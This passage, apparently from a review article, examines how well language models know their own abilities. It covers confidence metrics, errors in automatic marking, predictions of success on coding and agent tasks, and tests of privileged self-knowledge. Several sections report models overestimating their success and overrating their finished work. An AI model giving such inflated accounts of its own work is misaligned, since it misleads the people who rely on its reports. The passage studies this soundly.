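Normalised information can't rule this explanation out, because it adjusts only for the overall share of correct answers. All four models got between 43% and 60% of the TriviaQA questions right, so the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct was nearly the same for each (0.971 to 0.995 bits). The adjustment therefore made almost no difference, and normalised information ranked the models exactly as the type 2 AUROC did. It avoided the flaw in the M-ratio, but it didn't control for ability as the M-ratio was meant to.

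### How marking errors can look like self-knowledge

Marking errors could also explain the link between low accuracy and informative confidence. In the companion study, which covers the same answers from three of the four models, a person checked 1,200 of the marking program's decisions. The missed-match rate was 30.1%, while false matches were much rarer, at 1.3%. Incomplete lists of accepted names caused 57% of the misses, wordy answers 32%, and answers just below the similarity threshold 11%. Cacioli assumed that the misses affected every model and temperature equally, which would keep comparisons valid. Changing the similarity threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 moved the AUROC by at most 0.007, but this offers limited reassurance because a new threshold mainly affects the borderline 11% and does little about missing names or wordy answers.

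Even a uniform miss rate would not have made the comparisons safe, because the effect depends on which answers the program misses. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right. It reports high confidence on 30 of its right answers, and low confidence on the other 30 and on all 40 wrong ones. Its type 2 AUROC is 0.75. If the program then marks 30 right answers as wrong, the model's apparent self-knowledge could go up or down:

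| Right answers that the program marks wrong | Apparent accuracy | Apparent type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.75 |
| 30 chosen at random | 30% | 0.64 |
| The 30 with low confidence | 30% | 1.00 |
| The 30 with high confidence | 30% | 0.29 |

The model and its confidence are the same in every row. When the program marks the low-confidence right answers as wrong, the model looks less accurate but perfectly able to spot its own errors. Such mistakes could produce a link like the one in version 2. If the program marked right answers as wrong at random, accuracy and AUROC would both fall.

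For random misses there is a simple formula, where m is the share of supposedly wrong answers that are actually right:

apparent AUROC = (1 − m) × true AUROC + m × 0.5

In the example, m is 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43, which gives 0.57 × 0.75 + 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.64.

In version 2, confidence removed 14% of the uncertainty about whether Gemma's TriviaQA answers were right, and 33% for Mistral's. Near misses and marking errors could each account for some of that gap, so it can't be attributed to a difference in self-knowledge alone.

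Normalised information stayed stable between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, while accuracy changed. In the companion study, AUROC rose with temperature in every case, by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest settings. That study covered a wider range of temperatures, and its equal-width bins suited some temperatures better than others, so its result is weaker evidence that temperature changes how informative confidence is.

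These problems can also affect other papers. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 larger models on 524 questions and also found that accuracy and self-monitoring ranked models in roughly opposite orders. The paper cites the earlier analysis of free answers as independent support. Cacioli has since replaced the M-ratio in that analysis, which reversed its main finding about the models, so it no longer provides the support originally cited. In the 33-model *Atlas*, Cacioli also reports a scoring error in the analysis of the battery and retracts a claim that DeepSeek-R1's decisions to keep or withdraw answers were the reverse of what they should have been.

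### How often researchers check the marking

Few researchers check their automatic marking against human marking. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generated by language models. Sixty-one used automatic marking, and only 14 of these (23%) compared it with human marking.

Ilia and Aziz tested how the quality of marking affects the ranking of confidence measures. They had people mark four small models' answers to questions from TriviaQA and another question set, and used the AUROC to rank seven ways of measuring confidence. They then repeated the ranking with automatic markers of varying quality. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on TriviaQA, the best method under human marking was to measure how often the model's other sampled answers agreed with its main one. Good automatic markers gave this method an average rank of 1.5 out of seven,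 and poor ones gave it 6.3. Exact matching, the main rule in Cacioli's program, was among the poor markers when Ilia and Aziz tested it on Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers.

AUROC generally fell most for the most informative methods. Random marking errors would have this effect, because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 and so lower the highest scores most. Bad marking can therefore make a model's self-knowledge look weaker than it is, as well as stronger.

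Some marking errors favour one confidence measure over another. Suppose longer answers tend to get lower confidence, and the marker tends to reject long answers even when they are right. Low confidence will then coincide with the marker's mistakes, and the confidence measure will score better than it should. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that any bias shared by confidence and marking shifts the AUROC systematically, so collecting more answers won't remove the shift.

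Exact matching mostly avoids this problem when the answer is a number or an option letter. But *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that the bias can return if the grading program marks responses it can't read as wrong, and whether it can read a response depends on the response's length. TriviaQA answers are more prone to the problem, since wordiness accounted for about a third of the misses in Cacioli's check.

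A language model can often recognise a correct answer in unexpected wording. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark TriviaQA answers, citing a test in which GPT-4o agreed with human marking on 97% of 336 questions. That is much better than Cacioli's program, but high overall agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate AUROC. Ilia and Aziz found that a marker's quality only roughly predicts how much it will distort the AUROC, because the distortion also depends on how the marker's errors relate to confidence. To guard against this, people could re-mark a separate sample of each model's answers, including many that the model gave confidently and the automatic marker judged wrong.

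Errors in reading the confidence figures can matter as much as errors in marking, as with the 980 invented ratings for GPT-oss-120B, but some make almost no difference. For DeepSeek-R1, the *Atlas* software took the confidence figure from the model's reasoning instead of its final response on 5.5% of the questions. Using the final figures changed the AUROC only from 0.769 to 0.766.

### Differences between subjects

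On TriviaQA, normalised information was highest in arts and literature for all four models. It was lowest in geography for Gemma and in science and technology for the other three.

The *Atlas* tests a similar question with newer and stronger models. Cacioli divided 1,500 MMLU questions into six groups of 250 and calculated each model's type 2 AUROC in each group:

| Subject group | Average AUROC | Models for which it was best | Models for which it was worst |
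|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

These questions are multiple-choice, so marking is much less of a problem, and the models stated their confidence directly. This makes the overlap with TriviaQA on science interesting, but the two analyses differ in too many ways for one to confirm the other.

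Only the applied and professional group clearly stands out. Its average was reliably higher than every other group's except factual recall, and it came first every time Cacioli resampled the questions. Formal reasoning and natural science were usually the bottom two, but the data can't show which is lower. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the applied questions had the lowest accuracy of any group (83%) and the humanities questions the highest (92%).

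Cacioli suggests that applied questions in fields such as law and medicine often depend on recalling a specific fact, so a model may have clearer information about whether it knows the answer, whereas it can get a formal problem wrong through steps that each look plausible. The *Atlas* doesn't test this explanation. The groups are also loose, since models that did well on one subject were no more likely to do well on another from the same group than on one from a different group.

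The averages are a poor guide to any particular model. When Cacioli split each model's questions in half and calculated the pattern across the six groups for each half, the typical correlation between the two patterns was only 0.16. Half of the results for a single model and group are based on 20 errors or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49, about chance level, on natural science. That gap is too large to attribute to the sampling of questions, but it comes from an incomplete run of 981 questions.

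Confidence also varied more than correctness when a model was tested twice. Cacioli ran another model, GLM-5, twice, three months apart, with the same prompt and settings. On 98.5% of the 598 questions in both runs, the model was either right both times or wrong both times, but the correlation between its confidence ratings in the two runs was 0.71. To learn whether a model's confidence is informative on chemistry questions, for example, a developer would need to test that model on many more of them, including enough that it gets wrong.

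## Experiments in which models predict success before trying a task

In most of the experiments so far, a model rated an answer it had already given. Someone deciding whether to give a model a task has to ask how likely it is to succeed before it starts, when it has only the task to go on. Confidence stated before an attempt is therefore the most direct evidence of whether models know what they can do.

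The best-known early work is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, without seeing any proposed answer. The models predicted well and partly generalized to new kinds of questions, though their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those. But because these predictions required special training, they don't show what a model would tell an ordinary user. Later researchers have mostly asked models directly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues also widened the question from "do I know this?" to "will I succeed?", which covers tasks with many steps.

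### Short coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested models' confidence before they attempted tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that each require writing a single function. The model read a task and replied only with its estimated chance, as a percentage, of solving it in one attempt. In the prompt, the researchers told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task separately.

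Barkan and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models and reasoning models with their reasoning switched off, because a reasoning model could write the whole function in its hidden reasoning before estimating whether it would succeed. The results therefore describe models' first impressions of a task, and models with time to think might predict their success more accurately.

The Llama, GPT and Claude models were all overconfident, and most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Only the Claude family improved with general capability. Its overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and its AUROC seemed to rise, though most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

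The tasks were neither too easy nor too hard for this purpose. All the models in the original comparison solved the same 271 tasks and failed the same 193, so each model's success rate must have been between 24% and 83%. A model could predict its outcomes on these shared successes and failures, which make up 41% of the tasks, by judging how hard a task is for language models in general, without any information specific to itself.

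These estimates can be only weakly informative, as the results for GPT-4.1 show. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), an earlier online post about the coding tasks, describes a scenario in which a model earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, on a mix of tasks of which it can solve half. If GPT-4.1 took every task to which it gave more than a 50% chance of success, it would take all of them and break even. With the best cut-off, 97%, its average profit would be only about 10 cents per task. Under these rules, the average profit is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks the model takes and the share of unsolvable tasks it takes, so that difference was about 20 percentage points at the best cut-off.

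### Treating "I can" as a yes-or-no response

Signal detection theory can describe these predictions in the same way as judgments about buggy and clean programs. The two classes are the tasks a model later solves and the tasks it later fails, and the response is "I can" or "I can't". An "I can" response is a hit if the model then solves the task and a false alarm if it fails.

Suppose a model says "I can" on 90% of the tasks it solves and 70% of those it fails:

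d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.70) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76

c = −½ [z(0.90) + z(0.70)] = −½ (1.28 + 0.52) = −0.90

The d′ of 0.76 indicates weak sensitivity, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.70. The negative criterion indicates a strong bias towards predicting success. A prompt urging caution might correct the bias, but it would not give the model better information about which tasks it will fail.

Suppose the model tries 100 tasks and solves 50. We can compare its predictions with those of a model that has the same d′ but no lean:

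| | "I can" on solved tasks | "I can" on failed tasks | "I can" is right | "I can't" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = −0.90 | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 56% | 75% |
| c = 0 | 32 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 65% | 65% |

The model that leans towards predicting success predicts failure only 20 times, but 15 of those predictions are correct. A user can therefore learn more from an overconfident model's rare predictions of failure than from its predictions of success.

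A lean towards yes isn't always overconfidence. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the model solves a share p of the tasks, the best criterion is:

best c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

With a d′ of 0.76, a criterion of −0.90 is about right for a model that solves two thirds of its tasks. It is too optimistic for a model that solves half, where the best value is 0, and too cautious for one that solves 90%, where the best value is −2.9.

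The calculation assumes that the model has an internal impression of how feasible each task is, and that this impression follows a bell curve of the same width for solved and failed tasks. A researcher can't test this with a single pair of rates, but can check it with a z-ROC if the model gives percentages.

The calculation also assumes that every task belongs to one class or the other. A task that a model solves on six attempts out of ten belongs to neither, and if the model attempts it only once, as in Barkan and colleagues' experiment on BigCodeBench, its class depends on chance. Even a model whose predicted probabilities were exactly right would then seem to make mistakes.

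d′ has no finite value when both rates are 100%, as GPT-4.1's were with a cut-off of 50%. With a cut-off of 97%, the same estimates give a d′ of about 0.5, if the two curves are equally wide. Being able to change the cut-off is a good reason to ask for a percentage instead of a yes or no.

These results can't provide an M-ratio, because writing a function isn't a two-choice task. The 0.76 describes only the model's predictions. A researcher could ask the model how sure it is of each "I can" or "I can't" and calculate an M-ratio from those ratings, but it would measure how efficiently the model judges its own predictions rather than its programming.

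### How the choice of tasks changes the score

A model's AUROC also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model that knows its exact chance of success on every task might be tested on two sets of tasks. In the first set, its chance is 60% on half the tasks and 40% on the rest. In the second, it is 90% on half and 10% on the rest. The model has perfect self-knowledge and solves half the tasks in both sets, but its AUROC is higher in the second.

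In the first set, 60% of its successes come from the easier half and 60% of its failures come from the harder half. A randomly chosen success therefore has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the two tie with probability 0.48. The AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.90 for the second set:

| Model's chances of success | What the model knows | AUROC |
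|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | Its exact chance on each task | 0.60 |
| 90% or 10% | Its exact chance on each task | 0.90 |
| 90% or 10% | Which kind of task it faces, correct 75% of the time | 0.70 |

The model in the last row often misjudges its chances, yet it scores higher than the model with perfect knowledge in the first row. Controlling for the overall success rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because that rate is 50% in every row.

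Barkan and colleagues recognise that BigCodeBench might be a "low contrast" set, in which easier and harder tasks are inherently hard to tell apart. They argue that trends within a family of models are still meaningful because every model is given the same tasks. This helps, but the tasks can vary widely in difficulty for one model and only slightly for another. A researcher could run each task many times to estimate the model's real chance of success on it, then calculate the AUROC that a perfect forecaster would get. The gap between that AUROC and the model's own would be a better measure of self-knowledge than the raw AUROC alone.

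Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested separately whether a model could identify which tasks were hard and which attempts were going well. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, made several attempts at each task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and stated its confidence at every step. Over the first three steps, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 for distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, but only 0.61 for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. The 0.61 figure is uncertain because only 20 tasks had both outcomes. Combining all the attempts gave an AUROC of 0.69.

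Before a model starts, all its attempts at a task look the same, so the most it can know is how hard the task is for it. The untrained model knew little about this at first. In one check with random sampling turned off, it gave exactly 50% at the first step on all 64 tasks, and it began to rank them only after the simulation had responded to its first action. Hathidara then rewarded the model for confidence that matched the final outcome, which raised the first-step AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the exact reward. The model got better at ranking tasks, but its first-step confidence still didn't distinguish successful attempts at a task from failed ones.

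### Longer software jobs

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues could leave reasoning on because a model can't finish a long job in its reasoning before replying. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model fixes reported problems in real software. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a piece of Python. After each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a last estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the model in the prompt that its estimates mattered more than its success. The first estimate came after one tool call, so the model made it almost, but not strictly, before starting the task.

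Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. For most of the ten models, they didn't:

- All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.
- Four of the ten had a clearly higher AUROC after submitting than at the first step. All four were OpenAI models.
- The reasoning models predicted no better than the others, and some predicted worse.

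The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task and later fell below its starting point. The models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, which helped separate these from the tasks they would fail. But their confidence on the tasks they would fail also rose gradually, until the two groups were harder to tell apart by confidence than at the start. AUROC recovered for several of the models when they were asked to reflect on their submitted work.

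Kaddour and colleagues asked similar questions about 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before each attempt, a separate copy of the model made an estimate. It could read the software's code but couldn't change or run it. Another copy made an estimate afterward by reviewing the finished solution.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | AUROC before | Average estimate after | AUROC after |
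|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |

The models' overconfidence is unmistakable, but their AUROCs are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The uncertainty range for the in-advance AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so neither is clearly better than chance. Gemini's predictions averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary enough to rank the tasks.

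All three models had slightly higher AUROCs before the attempt than after it. None of the differences is statistically reliable on its own, but people usually show the opposite pattern, and a reviewer who sees the finished work has more information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before trying, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it couldn't be sure of the exact name of an external setting. The reviewer found the finished code reasonable and estimated 82%, but the code didn't work.

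Confidence midway through the task moved in the opposite direction from the earlier experiment, where the Sonnet models grew more confident. When a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.5 judged unfinished work, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The estimates dropped by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 points on attempts that failed, so the later ones weren't better informed. The experiments used different models and tasks, and the Sonnet models judged their own work. Any of these differences could explain the opposite trends.

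Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which reduced overconfidence in all three models. Such a reduction can come from a more cautious criterion, better sensitivity, or both. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on working solutions and 12 on faulty ones, so its criterion became more cautious but it got no better at telling the two apart. Claude's fell by 8 points on working solutions and 16 on faulty ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This looks like a gain in sensitivity, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

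### Models released since mid-2026

No one appears to have published repeats of these coding experiments on models released since mid-2026. The closest test of advance predictions is *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had eight models control a character doing chores and other everyday actions in a simulated home. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each of 100 tasks, each model predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet and gave its confidence that the prediction was exactly right.

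The models generally expected almost complete success. They lowered their predictions as they worked, but after finishing they still tended to overestimate what they had achieved. All eight models' estimates were more accurate afterwards than in advance. Their confidence separated correct from incorrect judgments better than chance at every stage, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.93.

Part of the initial optimism may have been reasonable. In about half of the attempts, the simulation interfered with the character, for example by making it drop an object or stop walking too soon. A model can't foresee such accidents by knowing its own abilities. But the accidents don't justify the overestimates after the task, when the model could see the final state of the room and the record of what had happened.

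Two other tests of recent models measured confidence only during or after the work, and their results differ on whether models are overconfident or underconfident. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and predicted its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average prediction was too high, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon.

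In *EarthRecord* (2026), by contrast, models answered questions about satellite records of land change, and some were underconfident. On questions that required only a calculation from the records, Claude Opus 5.5 reported 71% confidence on average and was right 94% of the time. GPT-6 Astra reported 88% and was right 95% of the time. Their AUROCs were 0.79 and 0.78, so the two models differed widely in overall confidence but had similar sensitivity.

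Task difficulty may explain much of this disagreement. If a model's estimates barely change with difficulty, it will seem overconfident on a hard set of tasks and underconfident on an easy one. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models' calibration on multiple-choice questions was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. The usual finding that models are overconfident may therefore partly reflect researchers' preference for hard tasks, and a current model could be underconfident on easy ones.

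Greater general ability and longer reasoning don't reliably improve self-prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared frontier and smaller models on four tests of how well they predict their own behaviour, one of them about capability, and found no detectable advantage for the frontier models. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on the gap between an agent's predicted and actual scores. Giving the agent more information about the task narrowed the gap, most of all at the level of detail the paper calls "protocol". A poor self-estimate may therefore sometimes come from a vague task description, which is easier to fix than the model.

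### Ratings of skill at a whole kind of task

People often ask whether a model is good at a whole type of task, such as medical prediction. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested whether models can judge this themselves, using 31 datasets from medicine, finance, transport and other fields. For each dataset, a model predicted a yes-or-no fact about individual cases, such as whether a patient has diabetes. It also rated its skill at the whole task, given only a description of the dataset and the fact to predict. It gave this rating on a scale from 1 to 5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a forecast of the AUROC its predictions would achieve.

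The self-ratings of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were essentially unrelated to how well they did. Those of GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, were somewhat related to its results. These are old models, and newer ones might rate themselves better.

Ren and colleagues found that, for all four models, the spread of a model's predicted probabilities from case to case was a better predictor of its performance than its self-rating. A model that gives nearly the same probability to every case usually isn't picking up anything useful. The spread explained 61% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across datasets and 27% of Llama's, and a user can calculate it without knowing any of the right answers.

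Broad self-ratings may also fail because a model's skill varies within a subject. Ren and colleagues had the models predict other columns in the same datasets, so a model might predict a patient's blood pressure instead of their diagnosis. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between columns within a dataset. A model that does well on one medical question could do no better than chance on another about the same patients, so a single rating for "medical predictions" would not be accurate for both.

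Some of that variation arises because certain columns are hard for anyone to predict. When Ren and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a conventional statistical model trained on each dataset, the share of variation that lay between datasets rose to 53%. So GPT-4o-mini was better at some subjects than others, even allowing for how predictable the columns were. But a user who wants to know whether its predictions will be accurate needs a measure of its absolute performance, and the model should rate itself on the exact quantity it will predict.

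### Comparisons with people

Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and four language models to estimate their performance before and after several tasks. The tasks included answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and Academy Award winners, and identifying drawings in a game like Pictionary, according to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, published by Carnegie Mellon University.

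People and models were both overconfident beforehand, but Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* reports that only the people adjusted their confidence after doing badly. Barkan and colleagues add that many of the models were more overconfident after the task than before it, much like the Sonnet models on long software jobs. However, some models did lower their estimates after failing when Barkan and colleagues offered them a series of paid coding contracts and told them the result of each attempt.

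The models' sensitivity usually matched or exceeded people's, but the comparison did not control for accuracy. Although both groups answered the same questions, difficulty may also have varied more for one group than the other, which could distort the comparison. For example, a set of drawings might range from obvious to baffling for a person but be almost uniformly hard for a model, which would give the person more opportunity to show self-knowledge.

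Nobody has made the same comparison for long coding tasks. Barkan and colleagues considered a human baseline far too expensive, since people would have to attempt hundreds of tasks that can each take hours. Without that baseline, an AUROC of 0.65 on such tasks is hard to judge. It is well below a perfect score, but an experienced programmer predicting success from the problem description alone might not do much better.

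## Tests of whether confidence reflects the model's own ability

A model could have predicted many of its results on Barkan and colleagues' short coding tasks just by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general. Anyone else who read the tasks could have done the same, so good predictions don't prove that a model knows anything about itself.

Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mind that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without observing your own behaviour. For a language model, the equivalent would be information about its chances of success that an outsider given the same question could not supply.

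### Why AUROC and the M-ratio can't identify the source of confidence

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 questions. One set of confidence ratings for A comes from question difficulty alone, and another comes from perfect self-knowledge:

| Result | Questions | Rating from difficulty alone | Rating from perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | High | High |
| Only A right | 10 | Medium | High |
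| Only B right | 10 | Medium | Low |
| Both wrong | 20 | Low | Low |

Model A's type 2 AUROC is 1 if its confidence ratings are based on perfect self-knowledge, and 0.98 if they are based only on question difficulty. The two sets of ratings differ clearly only on the 20 questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On those questions, the AUROC drops to 0.5 for the ratings based on difficulty but stays at 1 for those based on self-knowledge.

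The M-ratio doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects for the model's ability but not for how much an outsider could predict. The hypothetical model that knew 68% of the answers and guessed the rest had an infinite M-ratio. If every other model knew the answers to the same questions and guessed on the rest, an outsider could have produced identical ratings.

Researchers therefore need to compare the model's confidence with an outside prediction of its results. They can ask a second model to predict the first model's results, or calculate a difficulty score from many models' results and check whether adding the first model's confidence predicts its results better than the score alone.

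### Games that replace self-report

Researchers who study metacognition in animals can't ask for confidence ratings, so they give the animal a memory or perception task and let it opt out of some trials. An animal that opts out mainly when it would have been wrong may be monitoring its own uncertainty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this approach because language models are trained on so much human writing that they can produce convincing self-reports by drawing on that text.

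In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate, and tries to get the highest team score. The prompt shows which of 50 earlier questions the teammate got right, so the model can judge the teammate's ability. Ackerman had recorded the model's answers in a separate baseline test. If the model's choices reflect its own ability, it should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in that test.

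The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Ackerman used both sets in multiple-choice and short-answer form, and controlled for several signs of difficulty that an outsider could see:

- the subject, and either the type of answer or a human rating of difficulty
- the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters
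- for models that reveal token probabilities, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would answer correctly

With these controls, many of the 17 models still tended to answer the questions they had got right at baseline and pass on the others, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also correlated their decisions with the uncertainty in those probabilities at baseline. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. It is a more sensitive measure because it doesn't penalise a model for being confidently wrong.

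Visible signs of difficulty often predicted the decisions equally well or better, and some misled the models. For example, several models chose to pass more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. When Ackerman asked the models to rate their confidence, the ratings mostly followed visible signs of difficulty even more closely than the game decisions did, and followed token probabilities less closely. A model's choices may therefore reveal more self-knowledge than its stated confidence.

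Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Bias explains some of the other models' failures. OpenAI's models almost always answered too often, and GPT-5 was the most extreme case.

The controls mostly describe how hard a question looks to people. They don't include how often other models got it right, although the baseline tests produced that information, so a model could still do well in the game by recognising which questions are hard for language models in general.

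Animal researchers had a similar dispute. Critics argued that animals could opt out without any self-monitoring. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that progress eventually required evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour.

### Factual and reasoning questions

In an earlier interim report on the same games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...*, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by passing on some of the multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did so on the short-answer factual questions. This at first seemed to be the opposite of the pattern in people, who often feel that they can tell at a glance whether they know a fact but are less sure whether they can solve a problem.

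These question sets differed in format as well as in the kind of knowledge they required. When the researchers made the factual questions multiple-choice, several models that had failed now succeeded. Turning the reasoning questions into short-answer ones made most models do worse.

Even the effect of format came mostly from bias and unstable answers. On the short factual questions, GPT-4o passed too rarely and Claude 3 Haiku too often, while DeepSeek changed too many right answers to wrong ones between the baseline test and the game. When the researchers correlated each decision with baseline correctness, a method less affected by these problems, most models showed some self-knowledge on all four question sets, with a highest score of 0.32. The later paper, which added controls for difficulty, found no significant effect of either question type or format.

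### The Second Chance Game

In Ackerman's other game, the model gets a question from the baseline test again. Ackerman tells it, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing it that answer. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have answered. Any change of prompt can alter an answer, so Ackerman subtracted how often answers changed under a neutral prompt, where the model was told that its earlier response had been lost.

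Many models changed their answers more often than under the neutral prompt, but even the best managed only about half the possible increase. A model might do this by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or becoming more erratic. If it was really avoiding its first choice, it should usually pick its second choice from the baseline test, without becoming more uncertain. The interim report gives figures for four models:

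| Model | Chose its second choice, science | Chose its second choice, facts | Change in uncertainty, science | Change in uncertainty, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 71% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 73% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Grok 3 | 71% | 61% | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 61% | +0.19 | +0.30 |

A model that chose at random among the three other options would pick its second choice 33% of the time. In the final paper, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both question sets.

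Even with these checks, a model told that its answer was wrong could be avoiding the answer that a typical model would give, which requires no knowledge of itself in particular. One way to test this would be to ask it to avoid another model's answer and see whether it does so equally well.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared models' predictions of simple facts about their own behaviour with other models' predictions of the same facts. A model might have to predict the second character of its response to a certain prompt, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

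They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They then reversed the roles and tested both models on new sets of prompts:

| Model whose behaviour they tested | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Even with more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

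The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which suggests that the model wasn't just repeating facts from the earlier training.

The advantage did not appear on every task. Even after training, models could not usefully predict features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user (76.5% against 74.5%). *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model might predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in other ways, such as their training data.

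These questions are also about what a model will say, not whether it will be right. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally work out its response and then read off the second character. Doing this doesn't reveal whether the response is correct.

Tests on models without special training have given mixed results. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models generally predicted their own behaviour, such as a particular word of their response or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, better than other models could predict it (p = 0.021). But Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models could judge their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tests whether 15 models can anticipate their own behaviour, also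 without special training, but it covers only a fixed set of tasks in English.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the comparison to correctness. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly, without seeing Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, so Llama had no advantage. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model, which makes the tie weak evidence against self-knowledge.

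### A sense of difficulty that models share

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six test sets, covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model replied yes or no before attempting the question.

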